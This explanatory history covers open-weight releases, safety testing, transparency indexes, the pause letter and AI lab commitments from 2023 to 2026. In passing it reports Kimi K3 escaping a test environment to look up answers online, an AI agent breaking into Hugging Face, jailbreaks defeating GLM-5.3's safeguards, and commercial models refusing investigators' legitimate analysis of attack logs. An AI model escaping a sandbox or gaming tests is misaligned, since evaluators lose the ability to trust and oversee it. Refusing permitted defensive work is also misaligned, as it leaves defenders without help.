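The review left developers free to publish, as supporters of open weights had wanted, but it also made a concession to critics by accepting that the government might one day need to limit publication. An argument by academics had shaped the terms of the government's decision, although the decision did not require any lab to change its behaviour.

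California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage, and be able to shut a model down.

The shutdown rule was a problem for open weights because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener amended the bill so that the rule applied only to copies under the developer's control, and said he was responding to people who worked on open models. This change is one of the clearest effects of the researchers' criticism, though it was a change to a bill and not to a release. The amendments also made anyone else who spent at least $10 million adapting a model responsible for the altered version.

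The changes did not win over the opponents. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would still discourage developers from publishing their models, and that universities and small companies would suffer most. Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications instead of a general technology, much as they regulate what people build with electric motors. LeCun, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill.

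Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, supported the bill. With the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, they called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. Bengio also answered Li in *Fortune*. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour. After obtaining amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

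Li's concern about liability was reasonable, because a developer that could be sued for what strangers did with a published model would have a strong reason not to publish it. But the cost threshold exempted almost every university and small company, and they could still have built on models from bigger developers. The main question was whether those developers would keep publishing, and nobody had good evidence about that.

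California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people would use them. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. The veto left the dispute about open weights unresolved, and no American developer had to test a model for misuse before publishing it.

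### OpenAI publishes weights again

OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that R1 matched the score the best public closed model had reached 130 days earlier. R1 was free to use, alter and build into products for sale.

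Eleven days later, someone on Reddit asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would publish model weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy, but that not all his colleagues agreed and changing it was not the company's highest priority. On 31 March he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model within months.

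Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model twice. In July 2025 he said the company needed time for more safety tests, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Critics of open weights had been making this argument for years. OpenAI published two models under the name gpt-oss on 5 August. According to Commey, the larger could run on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller needed only 16 gigabytes of memory.

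The timing and content of Altman's remarks make it likely that DeepSeek changed his mind, though he did not say so. At the launch he said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States and based on democratic values, which makes most sense as a comparison with China. He took the wording of his admission from the complaint that OpenAI had abandoned openness, but people had been making that complaint since 2019, so competition better explains why OpenAI acted on it in 2025.

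The safety dispute shaped how OpenAI published the models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a test based on the critics' argument that if anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards and train it for harm, testing the model as released will underestimate the danger. OpenAI's researchers therefore acted as a well-funded attacker would. They trained the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

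The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It was slightly better than other open-weight models in some areas of biology, but added little to what people could already download. OpenAI took this as a reason to publish, applying the idea of marginal risk. The comparison with o3 is more reassuring, because the other comparison depends on what competitors have already released.

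This was a stricter test than OpenAI had given GPT-2. No law required it, and OpenAI delayed a widely expected product while it finished its safety work. But the delay didn't threaten OpenAI's income, which came from closed models that stayed on sale.

### Chinese labs begin to hold back

By this time most of the important open-weight models came from China. *Open Language Models* (2026), a Harvard lecture by Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects, lists eleven major ones from December 2024 to August 2026, and only gpt-oss came from an American company. Any norm about open weights would therefore have to include Chinese labs, which had mostly stayed out of the arguments between Americans.

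The American government was still unwilling to ban open-weight models. Commey notes that the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 supported them, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that the government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. British and American government evaluators tested it first. According to Forkast (2026), they reported four days before the release date that K3's safeguards did not block attempts at cyberattacks. Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

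The evaluators also tested K3 on 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, as TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on 20 tasks on average. Moonshot could therefore have defended the release on grounds of marginal risk, even though K3's safeguards had failed.

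That defence was harder to make a few weeks later. On 14 August Z.ai, another Chinese company, launched GLM-5.3 but kept back the weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai said the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and needed stronger protections first. Selected security partners evaluated the model during the delay, and Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

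Z.ai's rivals still had concerns about the release. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to the launch and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably speed up cyberattacks significantly. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple tricks got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They thought the release had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but accepted that defenders could benefit too.

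Ng's teaching company DeepLearning.AI took a more favourable view in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), suggesting that the alarm might exceed the threat and citing K3's failure on the Chrome tasks. But K3 was a poor guide to the newer model. The same article reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which includes those tasks, compared with 32.2% for K3 and more than 76% for the best closed models.

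### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot changed its approach with its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026. It said it had removed material about cyberattacks from training because it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It kept ordinary programming skills. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) explains that the cuts covered both the data and the simulated tasks on which the model practised. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

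Moonshot tested how well the released model and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills could find and exploit real software flaws. The results below are from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
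| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The released model is still much better at hacking than K3, so the cuts slowed an increase in danger but did not prevent it. They matter more in comparison with DeepSeek's model. Moonshot's full version would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's model, so the released version added less to what people could already download. By this measure, Moonshot reduced the marginal risk considerably, although the cuts lowered the score by only about a tenth.

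Moonshot gave up little else by removing this material. K3.1 Pro solved 65.7% of the tasks on a test of AI programming, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Someone who has the weights can also train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. This takes more knowledge and effort than using prompts to get around a refusal, so removing the material should work better against amateurs than against a government.

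Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's frank account of the cuts unusual for a model launch. Moonshot's reasons for making the cuts are less clear. K3 had been criticized for its weak safeguards, and it drew criticism again in August when it escaped from a test environment to look up the answers online. Z.ai had also just been through a similar dispute. Moonshot did not say that the cuts were a response to anyone's criticism.

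Legal pressure may also have led Moonshot to make the cuts. The week before the launch, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and limits on tools that find software flaws. Moonshot must have begun the cuts before then, since it had already trained two versions of the model, but it may have known the proposal was coming. The White House had also accused Moonshot in July of using banned American chips, which gave the company a reason to appear responsible abroad.

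### How long withholding lasts, and whom it delays

The case for withholding a model depends partly on how soon people can get an equivalent one. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a public closed model had first reached its score on a general index of ability.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 71 |
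| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon, December 2026) | 175 |

By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, only because no better open-weight model had appeared. The gap is wider in hacking. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. So a lab that keeps a model closed can expect to delay open equivalents by perhaps half a year for hacking, and by less for general work.

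A delay of that length affects attackers and defenders differently, and Commey built a mathematical model of how. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence services, can steal weights, build their own model or use one from abroad. Defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, often have fewer options. If attackers find substitutes faster, withholding a model hinders defenders more than attackers.

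In the model, each group has a constant chance per year of obtaining a substitute, written λ (lambda). The average wait is then 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative values are 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Access sooner is worth more than access later, so the model discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho) of 0.35 a year. The value of a group's access while the lab withholds the model is

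λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

This comes to about 2.09 for attackers and 1.90 for defenders, compared with 2.86 for a group that has access from the start. Withholding the weights lowers the value for both groups, and the formula gives attackers the advantage whenever their λ is higher.

The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). After one year it is about 39% for attackers and 50% for defenders, so publishing the weights would help a larger share of defenders than attackers, provided the model is equally useful to both. A third group, opportunists with little skill or money, would hardly ever find a substitute by themselves, so publication gives them almost the whole benefit of the model. They are the strongest reason to withhold a model, and the reason weak, removable safeguards can still be worth having.

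Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions about these groups, the benefits of access, and the harm from releases that nobody can undo.

| Policy | When it tends to be best | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model hosted or gated | Opportunists do great harm and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | Opportunists do a lot of harm, but wide access is valuable for defence | 31.3% |
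| Publish with safeguards | Misuse is moderate, especially if skilled attackers find substitutes quickly | 43.6% |
| Publish with minimal restrictions | There is very little misuse | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions and are not the odds that a policy is right. With wider ranges, hosted access was best almost as often as safeguarded publication (32.3% against 33.4%). Commey also lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers take to find a substitute. The model is more useful for showing what the two camps would need to find out than for deciding between them.

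It also helps in judging short delays such as Z.ai's. Early access helps only if defenders have protections in place before attackers get a substitute and before the weights come out. With Commey's illustrative values, a typical defender has about a 70% chance of managing this in a year but only a 9% chance in two weeks. Z.ai's delay may have been long enough to test the model, but it was probably too short for most of the world to prepare.

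One incident supports the argument that defenders need open weights. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, and the company's staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's recorded actions with leading commercial models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines. This is a single case, and a closed lab could solve the problem by exempting approved investigators.

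In early autumn, Lambert argued that events could disprove the critics' prediction. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without any visible disaster, and he thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Claude Mythos, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic had offered only to selected users in April, had been published. A rush of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed, which people called Black October.

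In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" understated the disruption ahead. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to lure people there. Black October doesn't prove either side right, because closed models and human researchers were also finding flaws, and many of the discoveries led to fixes.

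### Is misuse testing now expected?

Developers of the most capable open-weight models are now expected to test them for misuse, at least for hacking, but they are not clearly expected to act on a bad result. OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot each reported such tests on a major release between August 2025 and October 2026, though no law is known to have required them. The practice has spread beyond OpenAI, which had argued about the subject longest, to direct competitors in another country.

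The complaints about GLM-5.3 support the same conclusion. Fasano and colleagues said Z.ai's safeguards were too weak, not that it had failed to consider misuse. Their criticism assumes that a developer should have effective safeguards. Lambert and DeepLearning.AI disputed the size of the danger but did not say that testing was pointless.

Labs have so far lost little by following the expectation or by disregarding it. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.3 during its two-week delay, and Moonshot's model lost some hacking ability that few paying customers would miss. When the government evaluators reported that K3's safeguards did not work, Moonshot kept to its release date, and the only known penalty was criticism. Some of the loudest critics were companies that sell closed models, so a Chinese lab could easily dismiss them as competitors.

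The tests also differ in how much work they require from a developer. OpenAI trained its own model to be harmful to find out what an attacker could do with it. Moonshot's comparison measured K3.1 Pro as released, before anyone had tried to restore what the company had removed. Z.ai's partners had two weeks, and it is not known whether they tried to retrain the model. Testing a retrained model is more important for open weights, because a determined attacker will start by altering the model.

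## 2023–2024: GPT-4's missing details and the first public promises

Developers that kept their weights private faced a different complaint, that outsiders could no longer find out how they had built their models. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI launched GPT-4 and published a 98-page report that left out most of what researchers would need to reproduce the model.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Three years earlier, it had published GPT-3's size and the proportions of its training datasets, though not the data itself. OpenAI explained the change in half a sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

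OpenAI disclosed much more about how GPT-4 behaved. It published exam scores, including a top-tenth result on a simulated bar exam, and admitted that the model invented facts. A system card described tests by more than 50 outside experts. One group, the Alignment Research Center, checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, credits this combination of test scores, safety findings and admitted weaknesses with influencing the whole industry.

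Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave competition as the main reason for the secrecy and said safety would matter more later, according to Kahn's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* (2023). When The Verge asked why OpenAI had once shared more, he replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," as quoted in Fortune (2023). He argued that it made no sense to publish something that would become extremely powerful. But he said in an April talk, Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), that current models were not yet that capable. Competition therefore better explains what OpenAI withheld in March.

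The safety argument still had some merit, because others had rebuilt GPT-2 within months from its published method. But a lab protecting a trade secret would also hide its methods, so outsiders could not tell which motive explained the secrecy.

Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the AI company Nomic, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training set. The same lack of information had made GPT-3's results hard to interpret. Horace He, a software engineer, tried GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones, which suggested that it had seen the old ones in training. OpenAI had searched its training data for text that matched the exam questions used to test GPT-4, but nobody outside the company could repeat the search or try a better one. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language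 Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) made a similar complaint about the model's architecture, which security researchers could only guess at.

Rivals soon withheld the same details. Google had published the size of PaLM in 2022, but its May 2023 report on PaLM 2 did not give that model's size. Anthropic gave no size for Claude 2 in July. Even Meta, which in February had listed LLaMA's training datasets and the proportion of each, said in July only that Llama 2 was trained on a new mix of publicly available data. Secrecy about training data has continued, including among developers who release their models' weights. In 2026 Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

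These companies may have been responding to the same pressures as OpenAI rather than copying it. They all faced the same competition, and once authors began suing AI developers over copyright in 2023, a list of datasets could become evidence in court. GPT-4 did show that a lab could publish such a report with little harm to its business, since customers kept signing up even as critics joked about OpenAI's name.

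### Scoring the developers

In October 2023 researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton turned the complaint into a measurement, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A developer gets one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about its main model. In the original version, 32 points covered the resources used to build the model, such as data, labour and computing. Another 33 covered the model itself, including its risks, and 35 covered its distribution and use.

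*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that two researchers score each item separately and discuss any disagreement. In the 2025 edition, they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. Each developer can then dispute its score or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points that year.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
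|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents that the researchers found |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that developers wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven developers; the researchers compiled the other six |

The 2024 and 2025 averages are not fully comparable. In 2024 developers could gain points by putting unpublished facts into their reports, and they did so on 16.6 items on average. In 2025 the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 items and left nine unchanged. They also became stricter, so a developer that could once earn a point with a vague description of what its model could do now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained. The group of companies also changed, and two newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each.

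The fall from 58 to 41 therefore exaggerates how much developers retreated, but some of the retreat was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of developers that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. Mistral lost 37, though it wrote its own report in 2024 and left the researchers to write it in 2025.

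In 2025 most developers were still disclosing the same kinds of information as OpenAI had with GPT-4. Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of what their models could do. Six, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI evaluated their models' risks before release and published the results at launch.

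The index influenced some companies. All eight developers that the researchers scored in both 2023 and 2024 improved, by 19 points on average, although Stanford CRFM noted that OpenAI gained only one point. Wan and colleagues suspect that the biggest companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. That would explain why Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle in 2025, while IBM, which sells to businesses that ask about data and risk, scored 95.

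### The letter asking labs to pause

Most critics of the GPT-4 report wanted more information, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, it called on all labs to do so for at least six months. It wrote that the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose one if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that it did not want to stop other AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

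More than 30,000 people signed. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and three DeepMind researchers, but nobody from OpenAI. Pranksters added some false names before the official publication, so the institute had to tighten its checks.

Some of the strongest objections came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". In a joint statement quoted by Fox Business in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, she, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors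 agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for machine-made media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed those proposals. The DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google, published the statement and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploited workers.

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed the pause because they thought it would hold back useful research, and they preferred rules for AI products. Sam Altman said at an event in April that he agreed with parts of the letter but that it missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 after training it, Business Today (2023) reported.

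Mitchell's complaint about the wording was serious. A lab cannot know for certain how powerful a model will be before training it, so a verifiable pause would have needed a measurable limit, such as one on the amount of computing, and the letter did not include one. Even without a precise limit, it was clear that the labs had not paused.

Google said in May that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it published. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI. OpenAI did hold off on GPT-5. Altman had said in April that it was not training the model and would not "for some time", as The Decoder reported in *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. But he described this as OpenAI's existing plan, not a response to the letter, and said that work building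 on GPT-4 was continuing.

Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told the Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to halt the companies, because they were caught in a "race to the bottom". The letter offered no way to reassure a lab that its rivals would pause too. A year later, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, concluded in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that companies had "if anything" sped up. OpenAI and Anthropic did announce short delays in training in 2026.

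Lab leaders were more willing to sign a statement that did not commit them to any action. In May 2023, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others in declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Goudarzi, 2023). The statement was one sentence long and did not mention a pause.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

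On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. The companies agreed to let outsiders test their models, protect unreleased weights, and publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Companies could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

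The companies' promise to publish reports applied only to models more powerful overall than any "currently released", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "currently" meant July 2023, the promise covered most major models by 2025, but if it meant the day of each launch, a company could skip the report for any model slightly less powerful than the best one already released. The promise included no deadline for reports and no penalty for failing to publish one.

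Public warnings from researchers probably helped bring about these promises. The heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to the White House on 4 May, six weeks after the pause letter, and the Future of Life Institute later listed emergency meetings there among the events that followed the letter. But the institute had an interest in finding that the letter had an effect, and the only evidence of a link is the timing.

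The critics had less influence on what the companies promised. The companies agreed to publish something close to what OpenAI had already put in GPT-4's system card. They made no promise about training data, which researchers had complained about most. In September Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, observed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that no major company had committed to being open about its data. The companies also expected legislation, and their promises were to last only until similar rules became law. The reporting commitment is therefore best understood as a record of what leading labs already did, which the government then asked others to match.

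Companies did not always follow up on their promises. Wan and colleagues cite a study of the 16 signatories that found the least evidence of compliance with the promise to secure unreleased weights. By the end of 2024, 11 had published nothing on this. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 developers described their protections, some for the first time because the researchers asked. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures do not measure the improvement. Still, a specific question from researchers seems to have led to more disclosure than a promise to the president.

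At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies made broader promises about frontier models, those among the most capable of their time. The signatories included xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company assessed severe risks, what level of risk it considered intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

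The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. These exceptions closely match the two reasons OpenAI had given for withholding details about GPT-4.

Researchers had more influence on the Seoul promises, but mostly by cooperating with labs. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023 and thanked the Alignment Research Center's testing team, later the independent nonprofit METR, for its help. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so four days before the Seoul summit. Governments then extended the practice to companies that had no framework. Critics could also hold labs to definite, written promises, as they did in 2025 when several labs launched major models without safety reports.

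### Protection for outside testers

A company's own safety report is more credible if people the company did not choose can check it. But AI companies' terms of service often forbade necessary tests, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from films.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and others published an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", and more than 350 researchers, journalists and campaigners signed it. They wanted companies to stop suspending the accounts of people who tested models in good faith and reported flaws responsibly, and to promise not to sue them. Someone planning real misuse could claim to be doing research, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies decide who qualified.

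Companies adopted only parts of this. OpenAI already protected people who looked for ordinary security flaws, such as ways to steal customers' data, but its reward programme did not pay for reports of harmful answers from its models. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for methods that defeated its safeguards across many dangerous subjects, but only to testers it invited. In March 2025 many of the same researchers were still asking for a general safe harbour. The 2025 index includes an item on whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith testers.

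### What staff were free to say

Employees can see whether a lab has rushed its tests, but outsiders usually can't. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned.

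Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take back shares. Within about a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Altman's public apology links this change directly to the criticism, more clearly than in any other case from these two years.

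On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. The table compares their four requests with OpenAI's policies at the end of 2024.

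| Request | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks | Dropped them in May, before the letter |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body | An internal hotline, but no independent body |
| Freedom to raise concerns in public while protecting trade secrets | Published its rules on raising concerns in October, but kept its confidentiality rules |
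| No retaliation against staff who reveal confidential information after other channels fail | No such promise |

OpenAI may also have had legal reasons to act, because whistleblowers complained about its agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that summer. Anthropic had faced much less criticism, but in July it admitted that some of its severance agreements contained similar clauses. It stopped using the clauses and released people who had signed them. OpenAI and Anthropic had dropped the same restriction within a few months of each other, but neither went as far as the letter's last request.

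The complaint about hurried testing was harder to settle. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o, a faster successor to GPT-4, into about a week, and that staff were invited to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. It released the model on 13 May but did not publish the system card until 8 August.

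In September OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a launch over safety concerns. That month it also published a system card for its next major model, o1-preview, on the day of release. The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding partly to the criticism, but it did not say so. It also set no minimum time for testing, which was what the staff had complained about.

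## 2025: Models launched without safety reports

In spring and summer 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each launched a major model without the safety report that critics expected. Google and OpenAI had agreed at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not part of that agreement, but all three companies had promised in Seoul in 2024 to be open about how they assessed risks.

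| Model | Launch in 2025 | First prominent criticism | Reply | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March, as a preview | 28 March | It had tested the model, and a report was coming | Six-page card by 17 April, longer report in June |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | The same week | It was not a frontier model, so it needed no card | No card; some test scores on a website in May |
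| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | By 15 July | None from the company; an adviser said it had run tests | Card dated 20 August |

### Google's six-page card

Google described Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model. Three days after the launch, the newsletter Transformer pointed out that Google's announcement had not mentioned safety, and called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their own models might soon be able to help people make biological weapons. Gemini might have been more capable than those models, and outsiders could not tell whether it was also more dangerous.

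Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the card had still not appeared. Google also would not say whether it had given the model to British or American government testers, although the British institute had tested earlier Gemini models.

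The card appeared about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager" because it lacked important results, such as whether testers had tricked the model into giving instructions for a bioweapon. He suggested that either Google had not finished its safety tests or it had decided to keep the results until the model left preview (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google had earlier said that it completed tests before the launch, which supports the second explanation.

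Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller report with the final version. Nolan later wrote that this report came in late June, months after the full version. But Google moved the model out of preview only on 17 June, so the long wait was between the preview and the report.

Google's best defence was the label "preview", because its White House promise covered "public releases" and a preview is arguably a trial. But the public could use the model, and Google was offering it free to American university students. Someone can do as much harm with dangerous instructions from a preview as with those from a finished product.

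Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that companies were under more pressure than before to be first, and that nobody would sell a car or a plane and look into its safety afterwards. The new US administration was also less interested in AI safety than the previous one. Both are plausible reasons for Google to launch before its documents were ready. Neither is evidence that Google had given up on reporting, and it published the model card within weeks of the criticism.

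### Sixty British lawmakers write to Google

In late August, 60 British members of parliament and peers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They alleged that Google had broken its Seoul commitments by launching Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They also said that the first model card gave no substantive detail about outside tests, and that Google had refused to confirm whether government agencies had taken part.

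The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, which would have settled the dispute over whether previews counted as deployment. They also asked for a fixed timetable for safety reports, the names of outside testers, and the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5. In April it had avoided the question about government testers, so the pressure had at least produced an answer. But Google gave no dates for the tests, and a government test is much less useful for release decisions if it takes place after the release.

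### OpenAI and the word "frontier"

OpenAI gave a different reason for launching GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It accepted that frontier models needed such reports but said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, because OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored higher on many benchmarks. It released those two on 16 April, with a system card.

OpenAI had a reasonable case if the White House promise covered only models more powerful than any available at the time of launch. Its case was weaker on safety grounds, because it advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a system card. The GPT-4o tests had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld the model. Kahn and Nolan observed that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

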